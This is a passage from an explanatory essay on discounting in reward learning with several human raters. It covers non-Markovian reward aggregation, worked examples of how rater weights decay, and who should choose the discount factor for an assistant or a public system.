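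Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that avoiding the reversal requires a non-Markovian reward. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, and Pitis proves from a set of plausible axioms that no such reward can combine Markovian objectives with different discount factors. Pitis, Bailey and Ba list the main axioms in an earlier version of the argument, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*: the agent satisfies the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, is indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent, and doesn't change its plans merely because time has passed.

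If the two raters count equally at the start, then after t steps the impatient rater's remaining rewards have a weight of 0.9ᵗ and the patient rater's have a weight of 0.99ᵗ. The impatient rater has 39 percent as much influence as the patient one after 10 steps, and less than 1 percent as much after 50. To stick to the original plan, the agent has to remember how long it has been running and shift the weights accordingly. The current state doesn't include the elapsed time unless the designer adds a clock.

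Staying consistent can therefore lead the agent to make choices that some people would consider unfair. Suppose that at step 50 the agent can give the impatient rater a reward of 10 or the patient rater a reward of 1. Discounted to the start, the first reward is worth 0.05 and the second 0.61, so the agent helps the patient rater. The impatient rater might have accepted this at the start but will probably object at step 50. Making the weights equal again at every step would treat the two raters more equally over time but bring back the reversals.

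It is better to avoid combining raters where possible. An assistant that helps one person at a time can use that person's preferences. A delivery robot on a public street affects many people, so its designer has to choose between giving raters equal influence and keeping the robot's plans consistent over time.

### Whether to respect a rater's impatience

Even when all raters agree, the designer may doubt that the policy should be as impatient as they are. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that a preference for the present is often a rational response to danger or uncertainty rather than a character flaw. Someone who may lose their home next month has good reason to prefer advice that helps this week. An assistant that treats this preference as a bias will give them worse advice.

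A rater who has learned to expect broken promises may undervalue late rewards in a task where those rewards are not at risk. This is another reason to base the discount factor on the task's true risk instead of the rater's guess.

The harder case is impatience that remains after the rater knows the risks. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that people benefit from reducing it, because patience earns a larger reward when rewards grow over time. In that argument, success means a larger reward. Someone who dislikes waiting may know they could get more later and still prefer less now, and it isn't obvious what mistake they are making.

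The case for correction is stronger when people disagree with themselves. Before paying, the gym member wanted to exercise, but afterwards they wanted to go home. Both preferences belong to the same person, so an assistant has to side with one of them. Pitis and colleagues connect their impossibility result to procrastination, which suggests treating the disagreement as one between several motives within a person. But the patient motive may not always be the right one, because people can also regret having saved too much and enjoyed too little.

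Raters' impatience is also a weaker reason to discount future outcomes when other people bear the consequences. If raters prefer a factory schedule that saves money this year but causes flooding in ten years, the people downstream have no reason to accept the raters' discount factor.

Choosing any discount factor, including γ = 1, means deciding how much the future should count. A planner with no discounting will give up 100 now for 101 in ten years, which few users would want. The engineer who sets the default makes this decision if nobody else does.

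For decisions about someone's own life, that person has the best claim to choose the discount factor. They don't need to understand γ to do so, because an assistant that helps with savings, for example, could show them plans made with several discount factors and describe what each plan would mean this year and in twenty years. When a system affects many people, the organisation that runs it should publish the value it uses and what the policy would do under other values, so that those people can object.
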